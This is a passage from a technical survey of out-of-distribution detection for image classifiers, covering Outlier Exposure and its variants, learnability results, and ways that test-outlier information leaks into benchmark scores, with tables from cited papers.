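This safeguard can make s2 worse than s1 at rejecting familiar outliers. Suppose the classifier is less than 60% confident on 5% of the ID images. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must then set its s2 threshold no higher than 0.6. An outlier with p(i|x) = 0.7 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.665, so the detector accepts it. The s1 threshold depends only on p(i|x), so if 95% of ID images have a p(i|x) above 0.9, the detector can set the threshold at 0.9 and reject the same outlier. This would explain why s2 missed more faces and house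 numbers than s1 in the first table.

The classifier's quality also limits the safeguard. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, none of the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on OpenImages did better than an ordinary classifier, which missed 80.6% of the outliers. The background-class detector missed 93.9% with s1 and 84.5% with s2, and Outlier Exposure (OE) missed 84.6%.

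### Outlier Exposure at larger scale

Benchmarks will make OE look more general than it is if most of their outliers resemble the usual auxiliary collections. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) investigates this by comparing small benchmarks with larger ones.

On the small benchmarks, Outlier Exposure (OE) with 300K Random Images as the auxiliary outliers raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC over six common test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%, leaving little to improve.

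Wang, Vaze and Han then trained larger networks on ImageNet-1K and on three specialised datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft. The test outliers were unseen classes of the same general kind, such as other species of bird. The "hard" classes resemble the known ones more closely than the "easy" classes. The auxiliary collections were Places, which contains photographs of scenes, and YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million photographs from the web. The table gives AUROCs with the largest logit as the score.

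| Test | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| Aircraft, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

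OE with Places helped slightly on ImageNet and did worse than ordinary training on the other six tests. With YFCC15M, OE was worse on all eight.

Easy cues can explain why OE didn't help with birds, because a network can learn to separate birds from street scenes without learning how one species differs from another. But easy cues don't explain why training on the scenes reduced the AUROC on the easy bird classes by nine points.

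Wang, Vaze and Han attribute OE's success on small benchmarks to overlap between the auxiliary and test outliers in feature space. To measure it, they scaled the feature vectors to length one and found the K auxiliary images nearest to each test outlier. With N test outliers, the distance between the two sets is

distance = (1/(KN)) Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, aₖ)

where zᵢ is the feature vector of a test outlier and aₖ is one of its K nearest auxiliary neighbours. OE's performance fell as this distance grew, on both the small and the large benchmarks. A second measure of distance, which compares the two sets as distributions, gave the same pattern. In the examples they retrieved for CIFAR-10, the nearest training images to a test outlier were auxiliary outliers. On the large benchmarks this was not consistently so.

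This correlation can't prove that distance causes the failures, because distant outliers may also be difficult for other reasons. Wang, Vaze and Han ran a more controlled test, keeping the CIFAR-10 task and changing only the auxiliary collection. The figures in this table are average AUROCs with MSP. The second row averages four open-set tests, where the outliers are held-out or related classes, such as the other four classes of CIFAR-10.

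| Tests | Ordinary training | OE with 300K Random Images | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six common outlier datasets | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Four open-set tests | 88.9% | 93.2% | 87.5% |

Replacing 300K Random Images with YFCC15M, which is about 50 times as large, removed OE's whole advantage on the open-set tests. This again fits the idea that the source matters, since 300K Random Images and the CIFAR datasets all come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

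OE sometimes works on large images. It improved near-OOD detection when Yao and colleagues took both the ID data and the auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-1K. The difficulty at scale is finding outliers that are close enough to the ID data and still cover the OOD inputs the detector will receive.

### Lower accuracy under covariate shift

Training on outliers can also affect how a model handles covariate-shifted images, which show the same classes but look different from the training images. Ideally, the model should still recognise those classes.

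Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without OE, using the TIN-597 image collection as auxiliary outliers, and averaged the results over three training runs. OE improved the detection of unknown classes on most of their six test sets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It did not help on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from natural photographs.

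They then measured classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 classes under covariate shift. Two test sets contained images of these classes from other collections, and the third contained CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. OE lowered accuracy by over 10% under these shifts, and also lowered it significantly on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

The second result differs from those of Hendrycks et al. and Bitterwolf et al., who found that OE barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. The damage may depend on the auxiliary collection and the training set-up. But neither group measured accuracy under covariate shift in these comparisons, so their results don't contradict the main finding.

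Wang, Vaze and Han found a smaller drop with a measure they call Outlier-Aware Accuracy. It counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier names the right class, and a rejected image as correct if it is shifted and the classifier would have misclassified it. With MSP, the score averaged over all thresholds was 0.661 after ordinary training and 0.623 after OE with YFCC15M.

Li and colleagues also make the more basic objection that OE can't solve the problem because the network still has only the ID classes as possible answers. This seems too strong, since an OE network can express "none of these" by giving every class the same probability. The analysis by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows that an ideal OE network's confidence does depend on p(i|x), except for an ID image whose class is truly ambiguous, like the common side of a euro coin. The more serious limitation is that p(i|x) compares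 the ID data only with the auxiliary outliers, and adding another class would not fix this.

### Training against the worst nearby outliers

One response to overfitting is to alter the auxiliary outliers during training, so that the network also has to handle outliers it would otherwise get wrong. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a method, called DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning).

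They start from a bound on a detector's loss in use. Let R_in be the average classification loss on ID data, R_aux the average OE loss on auxiliary outliers, and α the weight of the outlier loss. The bound holds with high probability:

loss in use ≤ min (R_in + α R_aux) + α L W + terms that shrink with more training data

The minimum is over all networks that training could produce. W is the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary outliers and the outliers encountered in use, which is the smallest average distance the examples of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as an input moves.

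More data from the same auxiliary source can't reduce the term α L W. But this is only an upper bound, so a large distance weakens the guarantee but doesn't mean the detector will do badly.

DAL replaces the average outlier loss with the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the auxiliary outliers:

min over networks [ R_in + α max over D within ρ of the auxiliary outliers (average OE loss on D) ]

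The distance in the bound then falls from W to max(W − ρ, 0). If αL is 0.1 and W is 12, the distance term is 1.2 without DAL and 0.2 with ρ = 10. But the first term of the bound grows, because the network has to do well on many more distributions. In one experiment with very strong perturbations, training failed when ρ was 100.

Searching over all those distributions is impossible, so DAL searches for a change to each outlier's features. Each training step works as follows:

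1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of auxiliary outliers, and compute the features e(x) of each outlier.
2. Add a small random change p to the features.
3. Adjust p in ten steps to increase the OE loss at e(x) + p, minus a penalty γ‖p‖₁ for the size of the change.
4. Raise γ if the changes are larger than ρ on average, and lower it if they are smaller.
5. Update the network using the ID images and the altered outliers.

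Altering features takes much less computation than altering images, but it can't represent outliers that differ in a property the network's features don't capture. The altered features may also not correspond to any possible image.

DOE (Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure) changes the network's weights instead. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, use the fact that a change to the weights can have the same effect as a change to the data. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix M, then replacing M with M(I + aA) gives

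M(I + aA)z = Mz′, where z′ = (I + aA)z

so the layer responds to z as the original layer would have responded to z′. A small change to the weights can therefore stand in for a set of transformed outliers.

DOE looks for the change that causes the largest regret. For a network h and an outlier distribution D, regret is

OE loss of h on D − lowest OE loss that any network could reach on D

Some outliers may be difficult for every network. Subtracting the lowest possible loss makes training focus instead on outliers that the network could learn to handle. Computing this lowest loss for every change would take too long, so DOE rescales the network's outputs and estimates regret from how steeply the loss changes. A steep change suggests that the loss is still far from the lowest possible. DOE then updates the network to reduce its loss under the chosen change, along with the usual loss on ID data.

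Wang, Ye and colleagues report that, compared with OE, DOE reduced the average share of outliers missed by 7.26% on CIFAR-10, 20.30% on CIFAR-100 and 13.97% on ImageNet. The gains were much smaller when Wang, Fang and colleagues reran DOE for the DAL paper, which has the same first author. The table gives the DAL paper's results for CIFAR-100, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers.

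| Test outliers | OE | DOE | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.7% | 43.1% | 19.4% |
| LSUN | 16.3% | 14.0% | 16.1% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 26.1% |
| Textures | 50.4% | 49.4% | 37.6% |
| Places365 | 54.3% | 51.1% | 49.4% |
| Average | 43.1% | 41.0% | 29.7% |

DOE's advantage over OE was about two points here, compared with 20 in its own paper. Different training set-ups may explain the discrepancy, but the original figure is still a poor guide to what another developer should expect.

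DAL reduced the average miss rate by 13.5 points, mostly through gains on SVHN, iSUN and textures, and made almost no difference on LSUN. Training with energy margins, which doesn't search for worst cases, missed 36.3% on average in the same comparison, so a different loss and score achieved about half of DAL's gain. On CIFAR-10, DAL reduced the average from 4.7% to 2.7%. On the harder test with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it still missed 25.5%, against 29.4% for OE and 29.8% for DOE. DAL therefore makes overfitting less severe.

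A third method, DivOE, alters the outlier images themselves. Zhu, Geng and colleagues introduced it in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023). They keep some of each batch of auxiliary outliers unchanged and alter the rest in several small steps, each of which increases the OE loss. If γ is the share of altered outliers, the outlier part of the objective is

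(1 − γ) × average OE loss on x + γ × average of the largest OE loss on x + δ

where δ is a small change to the pixels. They call this extrapolation, because the altered images can lie outside the original collection. DivOE did better than plain OE in their CIFAR experiments. Because it works on pixels, the whole network has to process the altered image, which avoids DAL's reliance on existing features. But a small change to the pixels is unlikely to turn a street scene into an unfamiliar species of bird.

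All three methods assume that an altered outlier is still an outlier, and Wang, Ye and colleagues state this for DOE. This assumption is most likely to hold when the alterations are small, but small alterations also add the least variety.

### When detection is learnable at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Fang, Li and colleagues, examines whether any method could avoid these failures when it learns from ID data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID data, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible loss for every combination of ID and outlier distributions under consideration. Whether detection is learnable therefore depends on which combinations are allowed.

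A simple example shows why there can be no guarantee for all of them. Suppose the ID data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divide this range into ten equal bands. All the outliers fall in one band, but the developer doesn't know which. If a detector flags k of the ten bands, it wrongly flags a share k/10 of the ID data. Averaged over the ten possible positions of the outliers, it misses a share 1 − k/10 of them. With equal weight on both kinds of error, the average error is

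½ × k/10 + ½ × (1 − k/10) = 50%

whatever the value of k. A detector that knew the right band would flag only that one and have an error of 5%. More ID data can't close the gap, because the ID data look the same wherever the outliers are.

Fang and colleagues prove more generally that if every combination of distributions is possible, no algorithm can learn to detect outliers, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors make the same accept-or-reject decisions.

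The example relies on outliers that overlap with the ID data. Fang and colleagues prove that ruling out such overlap is still not enough for a class of detectors with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. However much ID data such a detector is trained on, it may still misplace the boundary, and the outliers may lie in the region it gets wrong.

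Their positive results need stronger assumptions. Detection is learnable if there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the detectors are flexible enough to represent any accept-or-reject rule. With enough data, the algorithm can then accept the inputs it has seen and reject everything else. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so memorising the typical ones is impractical.

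Detection is also learnable when the ID distribution comes from a known finite list and, for each distribution on the list, a single detector is close to the best for all the outliers that could accompany it. It is learnable, too, when the distributions' densities stay within fixed limits and some available detector makes no errors.

Wang, Fang and colleagues call these conditions strong and present auxiliary outliers as a way to weaken them. This works only if the auxiliary outliers are related to the outliers met in use. In the ten-band example, auxiliary outliers in the third band do not help if the test outliers are in the eighth. DAL's bound expresses the required relation as an explicit limit on the distance between auxiliary and test outliers.

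The assumption that ID data and outliers do not overlap can fail even on standard benchmarks. For example, when one CIFAR dataset is ID and the other supplies the outliers, very similar images of vans appear in both.

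## How information about test outliers leaks into a detector

Leakage occurs when information about the test outliers reaches a detector before the test. It can happen even if no test outlier was in the training data, and it tends to make the test score overstate how well the detector would handle other kinds of outlier.

### Settings tuned on the test outliers

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, has two settings. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax, and ε controls how far each pixel moves in the direction that raises the top class probability. For each set of test outliers, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and kept the combination that missed the fewest outliers. They then tested ODIN on the rest of the set. The result is supervised because the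 tuning images came from the same distribution as the test outliers.

The best ε differed between test sets. For one CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.0014 for most outliers and zero for cropped scene photographs from LSUN. A deployed detector has to use one value for all inputs, so separate settings for each test set are a clear sign of leakage.

ODIN gained fairly little from being tuned on the test outliers in this experiment. It missed 8.1% of the cropped LSUN images when tuned on that set and 13.8% when tuned on any of six other sets, two of which were random noise. MSP missed 39.3%. All miss rates in this section are for detectors that accept 95% of ID images. Liang and colleagues concluded that the choice of tuning outliers appears to be unimportant, but they did not include SVHN, where later researchers found much larger effects.

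The Mahalanobis detector in its original form has more to tune. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a score M_ℓ(x) at several layers ℓ of the network, each based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and combine them as

Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

Logistic regression fits the layer weights α_ℓ on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and outlier datasets. The regression is in effect a small binary classifier trained on labelled test outliers. If one early layer separates resized scene photographs from CIFAR images, the regression can give that layer most of the weight.

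Lee and colleagues also tuned both detectors on adversarial images instead of real outliers. Adversarial images are ID images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table shows the share of outliers that a CIFAR-100 network missed.

| Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
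|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 79.7% | 37.3% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 79.6% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| LSUN | 81.2% | 54.4% | 68.4% | 9.1% | 43.4% |

When tuned without outliers, the Mahalanobis detector lost 50 points on SVHN and ODIN became worse than MSP. Lee and colleagues say their method maintains its performance under this tuning, which is true of some other combinations but not this one. With a different CIFAR-100 network, for example, the Mahalanobis detector missed 8.6% of LSUN images under both kinds of tuning. Part of each gap may be due to adversarial images being poor substitutes for real outliers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

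### Withholding the outliers altogether

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) removed outliers from the tuning of both methods. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and gave every layer of the Mahalanobis detector the same weight. They chose the ε that raised the average score of ID images the most. The table shows the resulting share of outliers missed alongside the original, tuned results.

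| ID data | Test outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.8% | 51.3% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 3.8% | 40.8% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 29.4% | 64.7% | 17.5% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 58.8% | 36.0% | 8.6% | 17.4% |

Most results got worse, some drastically, but ODIN improved on LSUN with CIFAR-100, which having less information can't explain. Hsu and colleagues also tried larger values of ε, and they copied the tuned figures from Lee and colleagues but trained their own networks for the rest. MSP has no settings to tune, yet with CIFAR-10 as ID data it missed 33.4% of LSUN images in one paper and 43.7% in the other, so the networks clearly differed. On SVHN with CIFAR-10, MSP's results agree to within half a point, so the rise in ODIN's share of missed images there,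 from 13.8% to 51.3%, is the best evidence in the table that tuning on the test outliers had inflated its score.

Hsu and colleagues used the same ID images to choose ε and to run the test. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) criticises this practice because it too may produce overestimates. The effect is probably small when the images are used only to choose one setting from six values.

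A detector can score well without leakage. Hsu and colleagues also proposed a classifier that computes each logit as a ratio hₖ(x)/g(x), where g(x) is meant to capture whether the input is in-distribution, and uses the largest hₖ(x) as the score. Without using any outliers, it missed fewer of the test outliers than the tuned versions of ODIN and Mahalanobis in five of six comparisons. The exception was SVHN with CIFAR-100, where it missed 23.0% of them.

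The GAN-based method described earlier comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose among 126 combinations of 21 weights for the outlier loss, two batch sizes and three learning rates. They describe the method as trained only on in-distribution data, which is true of the training images, but they used outliers to choose the settings.

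In their tests, the method reduced the share of LSUN images that a CIFAR-10 classifier missed from 86.0% to 60.9%. When Hendrycks and colleagues reran the method without this tuning, the false alarm rate at 95% detection rose on CIFAR-10, as described earlier, and barely changed on CIFAR-100 (66.6% before, 66.2% after). The two groups used different networks and opposite definitions of the positive class, so we can't tell how much of the original gain came from the tuning.

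### Tuning on held-out ID classes

A developer who has no outliers can make some by leaving out part of the ID data. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, do this in four steps:

1. Pick some ID classes at random and train a network on the others.
2. Treat the left-out classes as outliers for that network.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and find the detector settings that work best on average.
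4. Use these settings with the original network, which has trained on every class.

They compared this with OpenOOD's usual procedure, which tunes detectors on images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Both collections also supply test outliers, so tuning on them may leak some information about those outliers. The table gives AUROCs for the groups of test outliers that include these two collections. ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF all reshape a network's internal activations before scoring an input, for example by capping large values.

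| Detector | Number of settings | CIFAR-10, near-OOD: usual tuning | CIFAR-10, near-OOD: held-out classes | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD: usual tuning | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD: held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 75.3% | 78.0% | 95.7% | 95.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| VRA | 3 | 88.9% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
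| PLF | 7 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Detectors with one setting lost at most about a point, while PLF lost around three. We would expect this if more settings let a detector fit its tuning outliers more closely. But leakage may not be the only reason. VRA also lost 2.5 points on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, none of which comes from OpenImage-O, so held-out classes may be worse tuning outliers for VRA.

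Tuning on random noise worked much worse for the flexible detectors. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, VRA had an AUROC of 71.8% when tuned on noise and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. Mondal and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors can change with the choice of tuning outliers.

### Choosing by the test score

A developer can leak information without tuning anything, by training several detectors and reporting the one that does best on the test. The detectors may be checkpoints of one network, or they may use different methods or auxiliary datasets.

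Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints of a detector. Each misses 20% of outliers on average across many kinds, but their miss rates on house numbers vary independently around 20%, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the developer picks the checkpoint that misses the fewest house numbers, the reported miss rate on them would be about 17% on average, because the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean.

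The chosen checkpoint probably is better on house numbers, because with 10,000 test outliers, the standard deviation from sampling the images is only about 0.4 points. Testing it on new house numbers would therefore not reveal the problem. Its miss rate should return to about 20% only on other kinds of outlier.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) show how this kind of selection can change a comparison between methods. They tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, once with fixed settings for ODIN and Mahalanobis and once with the settings that gave each of the two its best AUROC on the pair being tested. A third method, POD, which scores an input by its average squared distance to stored images of each class, kept the same settings throughout.

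ODIN beat POD on 4 of the 16 pairs with fixed settings and on 8 with settings chosen by test score. It beat MSP on 14 pairs either way, so choosing settings by test score mattered most where the methods performed similarly.

The choice of auxiliary dataset can have an even larger effect. The two collections that Jiang and colleagues compared, described earlier, led to miss rates that differed by 37 points. They reported both results, but a developer who tried both and published only the better one would gain 37 points from that choice alone.

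Selection is hard to detect from a published result because the rejected versions may not be reported. The appendix to the GAN paper states that the best test result is reported for each method, but not which results it was chosen from. An ablation gives a better clue because it shows the results for other settings. If the reported setting always has the best test result, the developers may have used the test to choose it. The thresholds for PSA on CIFAR-10, described earlier, are an example.

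Mondal and colleagues chose how many classes to leave out without using test outliers. Of the four numbers tried on ImageNet-200, the one they chose gave the lowest or joint lowest average AUROC for each of ASH, nearest neighbours and PLF. This is reassuring because anyone selecting by test score would have chosen a different number.

### Outlier classes shared between training and test

When the auxiliary and test outliers share classes, a detector can learn those classes directly. The first version of OpenOOD had this flaw, and version 1.5 corrected it.

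If the training outliers overlap with even one test set, they can distort a detector's average score across all the test sets. For example, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform predictions on SVHN images, then tested it on SVHN and three other sets.

| Test outliers | Outliers missed, ordinary training | Outliers missed, trained with SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 86.3% | 0.2% |
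| Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| LSUN | 86.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Average of all four | 89.0% | 69.1% |
| Average without SVHN | 89.9% | 92.1% |

The detector improved by 20 points on average over all four test sets, but leaving SVHN out of the average shows that it got slightly worse on the other three. Lee and colleagues labelled SVHN as "seen" in their results and left it out when comparing training methods. Readers can also recompute the average without the seen set whenever a paper gives separate results for each test set. Within one test set, researchers can compare the class lists and report separate miss rates for classes that do and don't occur among the training outliers. Comparing only the names may miss some overlap, since two datasets can use different words for the same thing.

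### Pretraining on the outlier classes

A pretrained network may have learned about the test outliers before the developer starts work. Fort and colleagues, for example, separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 using a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has labelled photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes. These classes were outliers in the test, and the network had already learned features that distinguish them from others. The ImageNet labels didn't mark them as outliers, so pretraining reveals less than labelled outliers would.

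CLIP raises the same problem on a larger scale, because its training data cover most everyday objects. Liznerski and colleagues built a CLIP detector that was almost perfect on ImageNet classes, but they doubted whether using CLIP this way was legitimate.

CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets and reported a median overlap of 2.2% in their 2021 paper. The overlap rarely changed classification accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain detected was 0.6 points. Memorised test images therefore explain very little of CLIP's accuracy as a classifier.

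But this only partly answers the doubt, because the developers searched only for copies of individual images. If CLIP has trained on thousands of other photographs captioned "hamster", it can recognize a hamster even if the test images were not in its training data. The developers also measured classification accuracy, not outlier detection.

Whether this exposure makes a score misleading depends on the inputs the detector will receive in use. If a deployed system uses CLIP and mostly receives images of everyday objects, CLIP's exposure to those objects helps there too. The score is a much weaker guide to performance on outliers that are rare on the web, such as a new kind of defect in a machine part. CLIP's weak result on handwritten digits before fine-tuning, mentioned earlier, is one sign of this limit.

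To measure the effect of pretraining, researchers would ideally remove the test classes from the pretraining data and train again, but this takes too much compute for a model the size of CLIP. They can instead test on images that are unlikely to have been in its training data, such as private industrial photographs or pictures of objects that first appeared after its training. Comparing detectors built on the same pretrained network also helps, since they have all had the same exposure to the test classes, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do without that exposure.

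### Outlier names and negative labels

A detector built on CLIP can also learn about outliers from words. NegLabel, a method that several recent papers build on, compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of "negative labels", which are words for other things. If sₖ is the similarity between the image and the ID name k, and nⱼ its similarity to the negative label j, the score is

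Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) / [ Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ) ]

where τ is a temperature and a high score means ID. This is the same score that Fort and colleagues used with the names of the test outliers. What makes NegLabel different is the source of the words.

Suppose the only ID class is "dog", τ is 0.01, and there are 5,000 negative labels unrelated to animals. Every image has a similarity of 0.15 to each of these labels. The last column shows what happens when the developer adds the word "wolf".

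| Image | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "wolf" | Score with 5,000 unrelated words | Score after adding "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Hamster | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Wolf | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The detector can reject the hamster using only the unrelated words, because the hamster doesn't match "dog" very well. To reject the wolf, it needs the word "wolf". If the developer added that word because the test contains wolves, the low score in the last column shows only that the detector can recognise a kind of outlier whose name it was given.

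A vocabulary is general if the developer chooses it without looking at the test classes, for example by taking words from a dictionary. A detector that uses a general vocabulary is semi-supervised, because the words serve the same purpose as auxiliary outlier images. Using a list of the test class names instead makes the detector supervised.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark whose outliers come from within ImageNet-1K's own validation set, compares both kinds. It tests NegLabel with four vocabularies:

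- 5,000 words from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, which mostly represent far-OOD concepts.
- About 19,600 names from a language model, which received each ID class name and listed 20 closely related things.
- The two lists combined, with about 24,600 names.
- The 522 correct names of the outliers in the benchmark.

The paper calls the last vocabulary an oracle and treats its result as a lower bound on the share of outliers missed, not as a detector's result. This is a good way to report a supervised result, although the bound is not guaranteed, since other words could in principle miss fewer outliers than the correct names do.

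The names from the language model are harder to classify. The prompts contain only ID classes, so the developers could write them without knowing the test. But asking for closely related things suits a benchmark full of closely related outliers, and the paper describes this approach as apparently superior for that benchmark. If the developers chose the approach because of the test results, their choice leaked some information about the test. Testing the same names on other benchmarks would show whether their advantage is more general.

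A general vocabulary can also contain the names of test outlier classes by accident. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so a list drawn from WordNet may include the exact name of an ImageNet outlier class. Researchers can count how many of the test names appear in the list and repeat the test without them. The results with and without those names are both informative, because a large dictionary would also cover many outliers by chance when the detector is in use.

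Exact matches miss synonyms and near neighbours. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, instead finds the negative label most similar to each test outlier class in CLIP-style text representations and averages these similarities. With PASCAL VOC as the ID data, the average was 0.65 for outliers from MS-COCO and 0.40 for those from OpenImages. A high average shows that the vocabulary covers the test classes well, but it doesn't prove that anyone looked at them. Adding slight noise to the negative labels helped much more on OpenImages, which *NegAS* attributes to the poorer coverage there.

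Negative labels can help without such tailoring. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares NegLabel with MCM, which uses only the ID class names, on ID images that have changed in style or appearance. NegLabel did much better across four sets of outliers.

Fixing problems in a general vocabulary can create another leak. *NegRefine* (2025) found that lists mined from WordNet contain many proper nouns and some subcategories of the ID classes, such as "blue-eyed African daisy" when "daisy" is an ID class. CLIP tends to match an image more strongly with a specific name than with a general one, so a detector may reject an ordinary daisy. A developer can remove such words by comparing the list with the ID names, which uses no information about the test outliers. But removing words because they cause errors on the test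 images would be tuning the vocabulary on the test set.

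## Comparing methods fairly across regimes

Two detectors can be hard to compare even when both are free of leakage, because one may have trained on photographs much like those in the test and the other only on ID data. A fair comparison has to account for this difference and match the question the reader wants answered.

### No shared images, categories or source

Researchers can keep training outliers apart from test outliers at the level of images, categories or sources.

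Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but the collection almost certainly still contained other images of CIFAR-100 classes, such as hamsters. After Outlier Exposure (OE), their CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, and these shared categories may have helped. Shared categories don't guarantee a large gain, though. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, even though the collection must have contained many cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

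OpenOOD v1.5 requires training and test outliers to belong to different categories, but both sets can still come from the same source, such as ImageNet.

Separating sources is the strictest of the three. Its effect also depends on where the ID data come from. Suppose images from sources A, B and C differ in some superficial way, such as how they were resized.

| ID data | Training outliers | Test outliers | Effect of learning the superficial cue |
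|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | It also works in the test and raises the score |
| A | B | A | It fails in the test and lowers the score |
| A | B | C | It may or may not carry over |
| A | A | A | There is no cue to learn |

The earlier CIFAR-10 detector, which trained on OpenImages and missed most CIFAR-100 images, is an example of the second row. Hendrycks and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet classifier comes close to the last row. Its training outliers came from the larger ImageNet collection with ImageNet-1K removed, and one set of test outliers came from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside Tiny ImageNet. OE cut the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 67.3% to 11.6%. Differences in image source could not have helped much here, so most of the gain probably came from learning about content.

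It is hard to separate sources completely because most large image collections come from the web. It is more practical to state the degree of separation for every test set. Two sources with different names may still supply very similar images, so it can also help to report the distance in feature space, which Wang and colleagues measured in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*.

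### How OpenOOD v1.5 divides its outliers

OpenOOD v1.5 specifies separate outliers for training, validation and testing.

| ID data | Training outliers | Validation outliers | Near-OOD test | Far-OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | The same 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
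| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | None | The same 1,763 images | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wildlife. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images.

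Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet to find and remove 203 classes related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. This filter keeps CIFAR-100's classes out of the training outliers of a CIFAR-10 detector and prevents the detector from learning to reject its own ID classes.

For ImageNet-200, the training outliers are images from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues provide none for ImageNet-1K itself. They found it hard to collect images that don't overlap with the test data, and they knew of no method that had succeeded with training outliers at that scale.

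### Results with and without training outliers

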